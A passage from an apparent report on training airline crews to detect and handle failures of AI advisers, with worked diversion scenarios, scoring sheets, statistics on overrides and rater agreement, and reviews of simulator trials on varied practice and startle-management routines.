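| Missed failures | 2 | 0.5 |
| Correct advice accepted | 940.5 | 891 |
| Wrong overrides | 49.5 | 99 |
| Share of overrides that are justified | 14% | 9% |

Even before training, only about one override in seven is justified, because the system gives correct advice much more often than wrong advice. Training prevents 1.5 missed failures but adds 49.5 wrong overrides, so it does more good than harm only if a missed failure is more than 33 times as harmful as a wrong override.

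Accepting more wrong overrides to miss fewer failures could be worthwhile for a landing aid, because a wrong override might mean breaking off an approach and trying again, while a missed failure could cause an accident. It would probably not be worthwhile for a system that suggests fuel-saving altitudes, since a missed failure might only waste some fuel.

The break-even figure also depends on how reliable the system is:

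Break-even cost ratio = (correct uses ÷ wrong uses) × (increase in correct advice rejected ÷ increase in errors caught)

In the example, this ratio is 99 × (5 ÷ 15) = 33. It would be about 6 if the system were wrong in 5% of uses, and 333 if it were wrong in 0.1%. Training that is worthwhile for an early version of a system can therefore be harmful for a more accurate one.

Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgements, can show whether the pilot in this example has learned to recognise errors or just become more suspicious. Under its usual assumptions, a pilot who only became more suspicious would have to reject about 20% of correct advice to catch 95% of errors. This pilot rejects 10%, so they have also become better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. They could do better still by checking doubtful advice before rejecting it, because a short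 call to air traffic control is much less disruptive than an unnecessary diversion.

Some mistakes will remain. Neogi and colleagues simulated a drone delivery service in which one vehicle had a degraded battery. No form of monitoring they compared caught the fault perfectly without false alarms, and monitoring also added to the workload. The simulation used modelled operators rather than pilots, but pilots face the same limits on time and information.

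### Why trust ratings are not enough

The simplest way to measure trust is to ask pilots to rate it before and after training, but a change in either direction is ambiguous. A lower rating, for example, could mean that pilots have learned when to doubt the system or that they now doubt it all the time.

Two pilots can give the same rating and override the system equally often, yet perform very differently. The pilot in the example overrides 57.5 times in 1,000 uses before training and catches eight of the ten errors. A second pilot who overrides as often, but at random, would catch fewer than one on average. A researcher has to know whether the AI was right each time to tell them apart.

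A single rating also averages over situations. A pilot with well-calibrated trust in TaxiNet would rely on it less on the clear afternoons when it steered badly, but their overall rating might not change.

Counting correct decisions is also misleading. In the example, someone who accepted every output would miss every failure but still be right 99% of the time, compared with about 90% for the trained pilot. Researchers need to report missed failures and wrong overrides separately, and they can only measure wrong overrides if some scenarios contain correct advice. They also need to be careful about how often the AI fails in the simulator. If it were wrong in half the runs, 94% of the untrained pilot's overrides would be justified, compared with 14% in normal use.

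### Measuring performance in a simulator

Landing success is easy to count and matters more than any other result, but it is a crude measure because a crew can land safely by luck or fail for reasons unrelated to the AI. Landman points out that researchers can't surprise the same pilot repeatedly with the same event, so they often have only one result per person. In a group of ten, one lucky pilot raises the success rate by ten percentage points.

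Researchers measure diagnosis accuracy by asking pilots after a run what went wrong and comparing their answers with the actual fault. This can show whether pilots landed safely because they understood the fault. However, a pilot may work out the answer only when asked, or may have known it in flight but acted too late. A crew that sensibly switched to another source without stopping to diagnose the fault would score badly.

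Response time shows hesitation. In one experiment that Landman reviews, an unexpected fire alarm and explosion sound delayed a third of the pilots in starting a missed approach. But a fast response can be wrong, as when all 20 pilots in the stall experiment levelled the wings too soon. It is also hard to know when to start timing the response to an AI failure. If the adviser's display gives no sign of an error, the fairest starting point is the first moment the crew could have found conflicting information.

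Researchers can also score how closely pilots follow a procedure. This works well for a stall, because pilots learn a set recovery, but less well for unfamiliar failures. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment malfunctions contributed to 55% of those incidents, and in over 45% of the malfunction cases the crew had no checklist or procedure to follow.

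Situation-awareness probes are questions about the flight that researchers ask during a run, sometimes after pausing the simulator and blanking the displays. Researchers might ask how much fuel remains or which runway is open at Airport A. The answers show what the crew understand before the outcome reveals it. But a question can also act as a hint. A crew asked about A's runways may check them for the first time, so researchers should mix that question with others about things that are working normally. A correct answer also doesn't show that the crew will act on it.

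Instructor ratings cover more of the crew's work, including how they share tasks, voice doubts and plan for the next problem. But the instructor knows the AI is wrong, which can make the right decision look more obvious than it was to the crew. Instructors may also favour crews who talk a lot, and they may disagree with each other about what good handling looks like.

Even detailed behaviour counts may not predict performance. In *Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck*, Mohrmann and Field (2026) found that their intervention increased behaviours related to managing contingencies. Several behaviours, such as dealing with immediate time pressure before solving the problem, were associated with better performance, but these links were not statistically significant after correction for testing many behaviours at once. It is therefore too early to treat a high behaviour score as proof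 of safer flying.

The last part of handling a failure is using the system again once it works, and this is easy to leave out of all these measures. If a scenario ends soon after the failure, a crew that would ignore the adviser for the rest of the flight looks as good as one that would resume using it after it was fixed. To tell them apart, the instructor has to fix the fault during the run, give the crew a way to verify the fix, and continue the flight until they need the adviser again.

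## From failure mode to simulator scenario

To turn a failure mode into a simulator session, an instructor must decide what the crew will see and when, and which responses count as good. Airlines already have a method for this, developed for engine failures, bad weather and similar problems. Most of that method also works for a failing AI adviser, but instructors need to design the cues more carefully because a wrong recommendation doesn't set off an alarm.

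### What pilots and instructors told the FAA

Cruit, Kochan and colleagues (2022), in *Air Carrier Training Recommendations to Address Limitations of Pilot Procedures*, interviewed 50 airline pilots for the FAA about unexpected events. The first ten were working instructors or evaluators, as were many of the other 40. Each online interview had ten questions and lasted about an hour.

When asked about the most surprising events of their careers, the pilots mostly described failures of engines, hydraulics or landing gear, followed by weather and by problems with crew, passengers or cargo. Few mentioned the aircraft's computers. Most had received some training for unexpected events, usually in crew coordination or in recovering from unusual aircraft attitudes, though one complaint was that the training contained no real surprises. They wanted more simulator sessions, classroom training and full-trip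 exercises, and many wanted to practise events that had already surprised crews.

Many of the pilots also said that they "wind the clock" when something unexpected happens, meaning they slow down and think before acting. When no checklist fits, the pilots said they adapt one they know, or rely on their knowledge of the aircraft and on similar events they have experienced.

These are pilots' own accounts, and the pilots rated themselves highly. Most scored near the top on every questionnaire, and the average score for trust in flight management systems was 4.31 out of 5. Cruit and colleagues conclude that the interviews are not enough to recommend a particular kind of training, even for an experiment. They say researchers should first measure how pilots perform in realistic scenarios. A companion report, *Human-in-the-Loop Method to Test the Effectiveness of Training Pilot Responses* (2022),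 recommends ways to choose the scenarios and score the pilots.

The interviews are also less useful for AI failures, because pilots can't recall failures of systems they have never used. Scenarios built from pilots' memories would include many hydraulic leaks but very few wrong recommendations from an AI. An airline has to start from a list of possible failure modes instead.

### Designing the session

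The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Line-Operational Simulations* (2015), a non-binding guide, covers line-oriented flight training, special purpose operational training, and line operational evaluations, which are tests. Special purpose training has narrower objectives than line-oriented flight training and need not cover a whole flight. It is probably the best place to introduce AI failures, because the instructor can start the simulator just before the failure and has time to run it more than once.

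The FAA's *AQP Instructional Systems Development (ISD) Methodology*, a template for airlines that design their own training programmes, has scenario writers first choose the crew skill to practise and then look for a technical problem that requires it. With an AI failure, it makes sense to choose the two together, because some failures give the crew no way to detect the error. If every source they can reach repeats the AI adviser's mistake, they will learn only that they were tricked.

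The basic unit in the FAA procedure is the event set, a fairly self-contained part of the flight with four to eight events. One event, the trigger, starts the problem. Another may be a distracter, such as a call from the cabin, and the rest provide context. The trigger can be routine, which suits AI failures well because they often start with just a recommendation appearing on a screen.

Next, the designer lists every cue and the earliest minute the crew could find it, which gives the starting point for timing their response. At least one cue must come from an independent source. Making the cues progressively stronger helps show how much evidence each crew needed.

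Workload and time pressure need a similar calculation. A session would reveal little about a crew's judgement if they had an hour to spare and checked everything, or if they had two minutes and could check almost nothing. In a diversion, fuel sets a natural deadline that the designer can calculate to the minute.

A scenario should leave a safe way out even for a crew that misses every cue. The FAA tells designers to write scripts that allow for decisions other than the expected one, and to let the crew follow their choice to its logical conclusion. For a diversion, that means preparing radio calls, weather and runway information for every airport the crew might reasonably choose.

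The crew should receive the paperwork and briefing they would get for a normal flight. The FAA (1978) required this in its first circular on line-oriented training, along with an explanation of how the training works. It also barred instructors from freezing the simulator to give a crew time to cope. With an AI adviser, the briefing should also explain where the system gets its data and that its advice may be right or wrong in the session, without revealing which.

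The designer also defines success before the session. The FAA template has five general criteria for graded sessions: the aircraft lands safely, the crew stay within legal limits or use their emergency authority properly, they stay within normal operating limits or justify departing from them, they act in time, and the outcome is never in doubt. The last criterion matters most here because it rules out safe landings that depended on luck. Each event set also has its own criteria.

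Finally, a crew of instructors who haven't seen the scenario flies it while others watch and correct the scenario. The FAA wants instructors trained on each new scenario before they use it. They then have to run it as written, without adding problems for a crew that is doing well. Airlines should have several scenarios of similar difficulty, so that crews don't arrive knowing what will happen. HaGen, the tool that writes hazard scenarios from incident reports, could help supply the weather and other complications for these scenarios.

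### A worked session: old runway data

In this invented session, the diversion adviser recommends Airport A because it is using an old runway condition report. Airports report runway condition on a scale from 6, for a dry runway, down to 0. An ordinary wet runway is usually a 5, and standing water more than 3 millimetres deep makes it a 2.

Half an hour ago, the thunderstorm now affecting the destination passed over A and left standing water there. A issued a new report, but a data-link fault kept it from reaching the adviser. The crew's own printout contains the same old report, so it doesn't help them.

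| | Airport A | Airport B |
|---|---|---|
| Flying time from the holding pattern | 15 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Runway length | 2,300 m | 3,000 m |
| Landing distance needed at code 5 | 1,850 m | 1,850 m |
| Landing distance needed at code 2 | 2,550 m | 2,550 m |
| Adviser's runway report | Code 5, 50 minutes old | Code 5, 5 minutes old |
| Actual condition | Code 2 | Code 5 |

The landing distances include a 15% safety margin. The aircraft has 3,000 kilograms of fuel at the start and burns 40 kilograms a minute, and the crew must plan to land with at least 1,200 kilograms, enough for another 30 minutes. This gives the deadline for leaving the hold:

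Latest departure = (3,000 − 1,200) ÷ 40 − flying time = 45 minutes − flying time

The crew therefore have until minute 30 to leave for A, but only until minute 20 to leave for B.

| Minute | Fuel | Event | Cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 kg | The crew enter the hold. The controller expects the destination to stay closed for over an hour. | None |
| 2 | 2,920 kg | The crew ask the adviser for a ranking, after a message from their dispatcher if necessary. It puts A first with 92% confidence. | The adviser's details page shows the age of A's runway report |
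| 4 | 2,840 kg | The cabin manager calls about passengers' connecting flights. | None; this is the distracter |
| 6 | 2,760 kg | Another aircraft tells the controller it is leaving A for B. | There may be a problem at A |
| 8 | 2,680 kg | The controller asks where the crew want to go. | An opening to ask about A |
| 11 | 2,560 kg | If the crew haven't asked about A's runway, the controller passes on a report of medium-to-poor braking there. | Direct evidence against the adviser's report |
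| 15 | 2,400 kg | Last chance to leave for A and still be able to continue to B with the full reserve. | The fuel gauge |
| 20 | 2,200 kg | Last chance to leave directly for B with the full reserve. | The fuel gauge |
| On the way to A | Varies | A's controller reports standing water on first contact. | The runway's actual condition |
| 15 minutes from B | Varies | B now has a 15-minute delay. Airport C, which the storm had closed, has just reopened ten minutes away, with a long, dry runway. The data link is working again, and the adviser puts C first. | Every report on the details page is recent, and the controller can confirm C's condition |

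From minute 2, the controller can get A's current runway report within two minutes if the crew ask. The run ends when the aircraft lands.

There are at least two acceptable responses. In one, the crew asks the controller about A, learns that the runway has standing water and calculates that they would need 2,550 metres on a 2,300-metre runway. They leave for B at minute 11 and keep using the adviser's fuel figures after checking them against the gauge.

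At minute 6, another crew notices how old the runway report is, but the radio is busy. B's runway would be long enough even with standing water, so they leave for B immediately and tell the company about their doubts later. They never find out whether A's runway was flooded. The extra ten minutes of flying use 400 kilograms of fuel, which is reasonable for avoiding a runway in uncertain condition.

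A crew that sets off for A can turn away when A's controller tells them about the water. At worst, they leave at minute 30, fly all the way to A and reach C with 800 kilograms of fuel, enough for 20 minutes. They would have to declare an emergency, but they could land safely. A crew could also land at A, where the aircraft needs about 2,217 metres without the 15% margin and might stop 80 metres from the end of the runway. That landing should fail on the FAA's last criterion.

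The scoring sheet covers the five parts of handling a failure:

| Part | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Questions A's runway report before leaving the hold | Questions it on the way to A, before A's controller mentions it | Never questions it, or does so only after A's controller reports the water |
| Diagnosing | Identifies the runway report as old | Says the ranking looks wrong but not why | Gives no explanation or a wrong one |
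| Deciding how far to rely on the adviser | Sets aside the ranking but keeps using figures that pass a check | Stops using the adviser altogether | Follows the ranking to A |
| Keeping the flight safe | Leaves for B by minute 20, with one pilot flying and watching the fuel throughout | Changes plan late but lands away from A with at least 1,200 kg | Lands at A, or lands elsewhere with less than 1,200 kg |
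| Using the adviser again | Checks that its data are recent, then goes to C | Goes to C without checking the data, or without using the adviser | Continues to B despite the delay |

The crew that left for B without waiting for an answer should get a dash for diagnosis if it had good reason not to investigate. The instructor also records when the crew first questioned the report, because a crew that questioned it at minute 3 needed much less evidence than one that waited for the braking report.

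I would keep the five scores separate, because in a total, full marks for diagnosis could hide a landing below the fuel reserve. The FAA template grades each event set and the whole session from 1 to 5, and it doesn't calculate the session grade from the event-set grades either.

### Debriefing

According to the reference article *Line-Oriented Flight Training*, the crew can debrief themselves before the instructor takes over, using voice and video recordings and written notes. That order is especially useful after an AI failure, because once the instructor has revealed that the runway report was old, the crew can no longer describe what they thought at minute 6 without being influenced by that knowledge.

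For this session, the instructor could ask:

- When did each of you first doubt that A was a good choice? Did you say so?
- What did you think the 92% referred to?
- Where did you think the adviser's information about A's runway came from?
- Your printout agreed with the adviser. How much did that reassure you?
- What would you have done if the controller had taken ten minutes to answer?
- Which of the adviser's figures did you keep using, and why?
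- What persuaded you to accept or reject its advice about C?

The instructor then plays back minute 2, opens the details page and explains the fault. The explanation should be specific enough to give pilots something to check on their next flight. For example, the instructor could say "The adviser can miss a runway report when the data link fails" rather than "You can't always trust the AI".

Ziakkas and colleagues want debriefings to follow Safety-II, an approach that studies how people make things go right as well as why things go wrong. This helps because crews may handle a failure well without knowing which of their habits helped. But crews that landed at A also need to hear plainly that they shouldn't have landed there.

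Some evidence supports coaching pilots in the simulator, although it concerns startle and surprise rather than AI. EASA's *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* summarises a study in which pilots learned a technique for dealing with unexpected events. Classroom teaching with simulator coaching was significantly more effective than classroom teaching alone, and the training fitted into existing recurrent sessions.

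### Adding a run in which the AI is right

If the AI adviser fails in every run, a crew can get every decision right by rejecting whatever it recommends, so they have no reason to learn to check its advice. The solution is to pair each failure run with a matched run in which the advice looks just as doubtful but is correct.

| | Failure run | Matched run |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | A, 92% confidence | A, 92% confidence |
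| Adviser's report on A | Code 5, 50 minutes old | Code 5, 4 minutes old |
| Crew's printout | Code 5, 50 minutes old | Code 2, 50 minutes old |
| Aircraft overheard leaving A | Leaves because of the water | Leaves because A has no free parking stand for it |
| Actual condition of A's runway | Code 2 | Code 5 |
| Good decision | Go to B | Go to A |

In the matched run, the storm flooded A's runway earlier, but the water has since drained. The adviser has this update but the crew's printout does not, so the recommendation contradicts the printout and looks odd.

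Always accepting the advice is correct only in the matched run, and always rejecting it is correct only in the failure run. A crew can get both right by asking the controller for A's current runway condition.

In the matched run, a crew that wrongly overrides the advice should also face consequences. B has the same 15-minute delay as before, so a crew that leaves for it at minute 10 would land at minute 50 with 1,000 kilograms of fuel, 200 below the reserve. They could still go to C. The scoring sheet now gives the top score for reliance to a crew that checks the advice and follows it. A crew that follows it without checking gets one point, because the same behaviour would have taken them to a flooded runway in the other run.

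The instructor has to hide the fact that the two runs are a pair. If both use the same airports on the same afternoon, the crew will recognise the second run, so the names, weather and flight details should change. The order should vary too, or crews will tell each other that the second recommendation is the good one.

Even when training includes a matched run, the simulated adviser fails far more often than a real one should. No airline can pay for enough runs to reproduce a realistic failure rate, so instructors should tell crews how large the difference is. The argument for matched runs is based on the behavior each kind of session rewards. Researchers could test it by training one group on failures only and another on both failures and matched runs, then counting how often each group wrongly overrides the adviser in a later session.

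Some of the extra cases could come from exercises outside the simulator. *Scenario-Based Task Design for Airline Pilot Anticipatory Behaviors* (Peterson, Baron and colleagues, 2024), a presentation that NASA hosts online, describes tasks that assess how well airline pilots anticipate threats. Pilots complete the tasks in their own time, because simulators are expensive and pilots are hard to bring together. The researchers chose scenario-based tasks over interviews and focus groups because they wanted to observe what pilots do. As of the 2024 summary, they were still collecting data on whether the training module worked and whether the measures were valid.

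Their tasks aren't about AI, but the format would suit the diversion adviser. A pilot at home could look at 30 rankings, most of them correct, and choose what to check for each. This would be an inexpensive way to practise noticing old data. The exercise wouldn't test whether the same pilot opens the details page while flying a holding pattern and answering the cabin manager.

### Three ways to simulate the adviser

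The instructor could run the real adviser in the simulator and give it the old runway report. The adviser's wording, confidence figure and response time would then be authentic, and it could answer follow-up questions as it would in flight. But it might not fail when the instructor needs it to. It may give less weight to the 50-minute-old report and rank B first, and a software update could change its answer after the airline approves the scenario.

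Altered inputs cause more trouble when the system uses a camera. Simulated images differ from real ones, so a vision system may fail in the simulator for reasons that would never arise in flight, or succeed there on a scene it would fail on in reality. Garib and colleagues regard the gap between simulated and real incidents as a significant challenge for AIRHILT, their simulator for testing pilot assistants. AIRHILT shows how to make such tests repeatable. A scenario file fixes the starting positions and the time of each radio call, and a stored random seed reproduces small changes in timing and spacing. Researchers can also swap one speech or vision model for another. The simplified flight model is suitable for testing assistants but cannot replace a full flight simulator.

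A scripted imitation is easier to control, because a programmer can make the screen show A at 92% at minute 2 for every crew. But if a crew does something the programmer didn't expect, such as asking for a ranking without A or entering a different landing weight, the imitation has no answer or gives a suspicious one. The script may also be tidier than the real failure. If the designer adds a details page that the real adviser lacks, pilots will learn to look for a cue they won't have in flight.

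In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden human operator plays the adviser and types its replies from another room. This method can imitate a system that doesn't exist yet, and is the most flexible choice for an AI co-pilot that holds conversations. But a person understands half-finished questions, notices when a crew are struggling and may help them without meaning to. Real systems also make mistakes that a sensible person would avoid, and an operator will find these hard to imitate. Operators may also behave differently from one another. A list of permitted replies and fixed delays would reduce these problems but make the method somewhat less flexible.

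For the diversion session, the best choice is probably a script based on recordings of the real adviser. The designer gives the adviser the old report in advance, confirms that it recommends A, and records its answers to the questions a crew is likely to ask. If an update changes those answers, the designer makes new recordings or retires the scenario. Where no real adviser exists, as with most AI co-pilots today, the designer has to use a script or a hidden operator, so crews will practise with someone's guess about how the system will fail.

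### Scenarios without one right answer

One objection to the ambiguous scenarios that Ziakkas and colleagues propose is that instructors can't grade them consistently. One instructor may praise a crew for caution while another marks the same crew down for wasting fuel.

A situation can be ambiguous for the crew but not for the instructor. At minute 6 of the diversion session, the crew can't know whether A's runway is safe, but the instructor knows that it isn't. In scenarios like this, the crew can practice dealing with uncertainty, and the instructor can still count missed failures and wrong overrides.

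Some decisions have no single best answer, and airlines already train for them. One example objective in the FAA template is to practise "solving operational problems that have no rule or book solution", with a fuel leak and a diversion as the setting. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, examined airline accidents in which the crew prevented a worse outcome. They found that pilots recognised when to depart from procedures and solved new problems by trial and error. A scoring sheet with only one correct decision would penalise some of that behaviour. However, they chose these accidents because the crews did well, so the cases can't show how often improvising makes things worse.

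Instructors could grade how the crew reached the decision. Ziakkas and colleagues suggest treating confusion as something an instructor can observe and assess. In their account, a good crew recognises that the situation is becoming unclear, says so, manages its workload and acts in time. Those descriptions are still too loose for a scoring sheet. Instructors would probably agree more easily on whether a pilot "tells the other pilot what they doubt before the controller asks for a decision" than on whether a pilot "communicates uncertainty".

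An airline can measure whether this works by having two instructors score the same recordings separately. Suppose they each pass 32 crews out of 40 and agree on 34 of them. Agreement of 85% sounds good, but two instructors who each passed 80% of crews at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

Kappa = (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.53

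A value of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so these two instructors are only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. That may be good enough for discussing a session with the crew, but I wouldn't rely on it to decide whether a pilot keeps flying. Until agreement improves, airlines should use ambiguous scenarios in ungraded training and limit tests to cases where the instructor knows whether the AI was right.

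Instructors can also train to score more consistently. The FAA's *Gold Standards Manual* is a course for instructors and evaluators that stresses the quality of their ratings, because managers use those ratings to make decisions about training and safety. For AI scenarios, the six recordings on which the two instructors disagreed would be good course material. If both saw the same behaviour but scored it differently, the wording of the sheet needs revising. If one missed the moment when the first officer opened the details page, the instructors need more practice at watching for it.

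## Unpredictable and varied practice

Experienced pilots can struggle with an emergency they have practised when it occurs in an unfamiliar form. For *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), NASA psychologist Steve Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies that matched their training. When the researchers presented the same emergencies in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. They were also slower to respond to events they weren't expecting.

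The pilots clearly knew the procedures, so they probably lacked practice at recognising when to use them. Geven argues that people have to learn this skill, and they can't learn it from a drill if they know what is coming and when. Aviation Week's *NASA Tackles Memorized Pilot Training* concludes more broadly that recurrent training may not be making pilots any better at handling unexpected but realistic problems.

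Casner advised varying the drills and sometimes surprising pilots. That is a sensible inference, but he and his colleagues measured only the results of existing training, so someone still had to test whether varied practice works.

### Withholding, varying and mixing

An instructor can make practice less predictable by not telling trainees what is coming, varying the details of a problem, or mixing different kinds of problems in one session.

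When instructors don't reveal a problem in advance, trainees have to notice and interpret it themselves. If the instructor says at the start that the diversion adviser will be using an old runway report, the crew don't get to practise noticing that the report is out of date.

Varying the details of a scenario helps trainees distinguish the cause of a failure from incidental details. If the old report always concerns Airport A and always comes with a thunderstorm, a pilot might learn to distrust A, or to distrust the adviser in storms. If the airport, the weather and the confidence figure all change from run to run, the age of the report is the only thing the failures have in common.

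Mixing problems makes trainees choose between solutions. After five runs in which the adviser used old reports, a crew will open the details page out of habit. If the adviser uses recent data in the sixth run but doesn't account for a flap fault, the details page won't help, and the crew have to recalculate the landing distance. Mathematics teachers use mixed exercises for the same reason. When every problem on a page is of the same kind, pupils know which method to use before they read the question.

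An instructor can use any of these without the others. For example, a crew could know that an old report is coming but not which airport it will affect. Or they could get no warning of a failure that is identical every time.

### A trial with 20 airline pilots

Landman's research group at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research institute TNO tested all three together in an experiment published in 2018. Twenty airline pilots, averaging about 8,400 flight hours, flew a simulated Piper Seneca, a light twin-propeller aircraft. Most had little experience of similar aircraft.

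The pilots practised flying with uneven thrust. When one of the Seneca's engines fails, the uneven thrust turns the aircraft towards that side. The aircraft also rolls that way, because the propeller no longer adds lift by blowing air over the wing. The pilot can hold the aircraft straight with the rudder and ailerons, but these lose force as it slows down. Below about 80 knots, they can no longer balance one engine at high power, so a pilot who is losing control at low speed and adds power will make the roll worse.

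Each group of ten pilots flew 14 practice runs in about 30 minutes. The runs were six take-offs with an engine failure, four low passes over the runway with a rudder failure and four with an engine failure.

| | Predictable practice | Varied practice |
|---|---|---|
| Before a new pair of runs | Instructor names the failure and explains the response | Instructor says only that something will malfunction |
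| Between the two runs | Instructor says the next run is a repetition | Instructor explains what failed and how to respond |
| Details | Mostly the same each time | Failed side, timing and rudder angle change; some wind changes, turbulence and poor visibility |
| Order | All the take-offs, then all the rudder failures, then the remaining engine failures | The three kinds of run alternate in pairs |

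The main test took place at a different airport with a short runway and a crosswind. The right engine gradually lost power during take-off, falling to 40%. The left engine then faltered for three seconds, and the researchers told the pilots that both engines were unreliable but usable. Finally, the rudder lost 80% of its effectiveness. The pilots had practised managing uneven thrust, but not landing with it. They could succeed by keeping their speed up, approaching steeply with little power, or reducing power on the good engine.

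Nine of the ten pilots in the varied group landed on the runway. Of the ten in the predictable group, two landed on the runway, four landed somewhere else and four lost control. Three pilots in that group added power when the ailerons stopped working. As the aircraft slowed to 80 knots near the end of the flight, the varied group averaged 19% of full throttle on the good engine, and the predictable group averaged 56%.

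The varied group also found the events less surprising and easier to understand. The training helped them manage the engine failure once they had noticed it, but not identify it sooner. They took 22 seconds on average, compared with 20.5 for the other group.

### How much the trial can show

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference in landings. If the type of practice made no difference, the same 11 pilots would have landed on the runway whichever group they were in. There are 167,960 ways to choose 11 pilots from 20, and only 920 of them divide the landings between the groups at least as unevenly as nine to two. Fisher's exact test therefore gives:

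p = 920 ÷ 167,960 ≈ 0.0055

The size of the benefit is much less certain. The 95% Wilson intervals, which are standard for small samples, run from 60% to 98% for the varied group's landing rate and from 6% to 51% for the predictable group's. Combining them gives a difference of between about 27 and 87 percentage points.

The assignment to groups wasn't completely random either. To balance the groups, the researchers moved two instructors and a pilot with more experience of light twins into the predictable group, which should have helped that group, if anything. Three pilots in the varied group had lost aileron control during practice and may have learned from it, but the difference in landings remained significant when they were excluded.

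A harder problem is that the varied group got all three changes at once, so nobody can tell which of them helped. The list of practice runs also suggests that some of the benefit may have come simply from practising something closer to the test. In the test, pilots had to keep flying after the right engine lost power. The varied group had done this four times in practice, but the predictable group had met a right-engine failure only on take-offs that they were told to abort. An airline could get that part of the benefit by choosing a wider range of cases, without hiding anything from its crews.

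The test came in the same session as the practice, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts. *Pilot Training Modalities in Aviation* (Szawranskyj and Choudhury, 2025) reviews 22 studies of pilot training and recommends simulator sessions with more variety and unpredictability, but it doesn't include the Delft trial, and seven of the 22 studies give no sample size. A more useful next step would be a larger trial that gives one group varied details, another mixed problems and a third no warning.

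### A surprise unrelated to the practice

The Delft researchers also checked whether varied practice had made pilots better at handling surprise in general, and found no sign that it had. Before the main test, each pilot flew a circuit in which the airspeed indicator began to read too low after take-off, with the error growing by one knot every second. Pilots could find the fault by comparing the reading with the aircraft's pitch, vertical speed or response to the controls, but their practice with uneven thrust would not help.

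The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify the fault, and the predictable group took 136. With only nine usable times in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance, and the data are compatible with the varied group being anywhere from 15 seconds slower to 51 seconds faster. Both groups rated their startle at 2.9 out of 5, and their surprise and understanding did not differ significantly. A modest general benefit is possible, but this trial is not good evidence for one.

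This result matters as much as the landings, and together they suggest that the practice taught pilots about uneven thrust but did little to make them resistant to surprise. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* cites Landman's work when it suggests that varied, unexpected scenarios could extinguish fear-potentiated startle, the stronger reaction of someone who is already afraid. The 2018 trial only weakly supports that idea, because even in the main test, the varied group's lower startle ratings could have been due to chance.

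In AI training, crews who practise with many kinds of old data may therefore get better at spotting old data but no better at catching a misheard clearance. If so, an airline would have to cover each important failure mode separately, with several versions of each.

The trial involved no AI, and its failures were easier to notice than many AI failures would be. Uneven thrust pulls an aircraft to one side, and every pilot said afterwards that they had noticed the aircraft becoming harder to control. There is no such warning when an AI adviser is using an old runway report. The varied group also knew that something would go wrong in every new pair of runs, so they only had to work out what it was. With an AI adviser, it is often harder to tell whether anything is wrong than to work out what, which is another reason to include matched runs.

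### General routines for startle and surprise

Another approach is to teach pilots one short routine to use after any startling or surprising event. This is attractive for AI failures because the airline doesn't have to predict what will fail.

The Dutch aerospace centre NLR and the airline KLM developed such a routine for EASA. *Startle Effect Management* (NLR, 2018) describes a trial with 40 volunteer KLM pilots in Boeing 737 and 747 simulators. Pilots who applied the technique did better at behaviours such as collecting information after an unexpected event. EASA's finding that simulator coaching adds to classroom teaching appears to come from this study. NLR also concluded that pilots would need more repetition for the training to stay effective.

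However, the pilots' task in that trial was to carry out the routine properly, so collecting more information may just have been part of following the instructions. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020) make this criticism in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots* and report their own trial, which also measured pilots' decisions.

In one study, 12 airline pilots learned a routine called COOL, which stands for calm down, observe, outline and lead. The pilot takes a deep breath and relaxes, calls out basic readings such as speed and altitude, forms a hypothesis about the problem, then makes a plan and acts on it. Another 12 pilots flew the same five practice scenarios without learning the routine. All 24 then flew four test scenarios alone in a simulated light twin-engine plane. The scenarios involved a wing flap stuck on one side,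 cargo sliding towards the tail, a false stall warning set off by a bird strike, and a failed airspeed indicator.

| Share of criteria met, on average | COOL group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate flying responses | 55% | 78% |
| Diagnosis | 50% | 50% |
| Decisions | 60% | 34% |

The differences in flying and in decisions were both statistically significant. Pilots who used COOL made safer plans, such as flying a longer final approach when they couldn't trust the airspeed, even though they didn't understand the faults any better. None of the 24 pilots worked out that the cargo had moved, but those using COOL climbed more often for a larger safety margin.

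The drawback was clearest when the cargo slid back and the nose pitched up sharply. Landman and colleagues had recordings of eight COOL pilots whose pitch became excessive. Five of them began calling out readings before they had recovered, even though the researchers had told them that flying the aircraft came first. One pilot took a deep breath and read out a pitch angle of more than 30 degrees while the stall warning was sounding. The researchers suggest that pilots may have been unusually keen to try the routine because they knew it was the subject of the experiment.

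They also suggested simplifying the routine and putting flying first. In *Easy as ABC*, Piras, Landman and colleagues (2023) tested such a routine, called "aviate, breathe, check". Thirteen airline pilots learned it and 12 did not, and all flew the stuck-flap and cargo scenarios. The routine had no significant effect on performance, stress or mental effort. In the cargo scenario, two of the 13 trained pilots selected full landing flaps, which made the aircraft harder to control, compared with five of the 12 untrained pilots. In the stuck-flap scenario, six of 11 trained pilots and five of 12 untrained pilots did so.

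The shorter routine may have avoided the distraction that COOL caused, but Piras and colleagues can't confirm this because they measured performance only by the choice of flaps. Pilots rated the shorter routine's usefulness at 7.0 out of 10, compared with 5.2 for COOL from an earlier group in the cargo scenario. The comparison is uncertain because the earlier group used a five-point scale and the paper doesn't explain the conversion.

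An earlier trial, *A Study Evaluating if Targeted Training for Startle Effect can Improve Pilot Reactions* (Gillen, 2016), used one high-altitude and one low-altitude scenario. Identifying the problem was the most important factor in success at high altitude, while managing time was a significant predictor at low altitude. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, trained crews did equally well in both, which Gillen took as a sign that the training had broad benefits. The result is consistent with a broad benefit but doesn't show how large it was.

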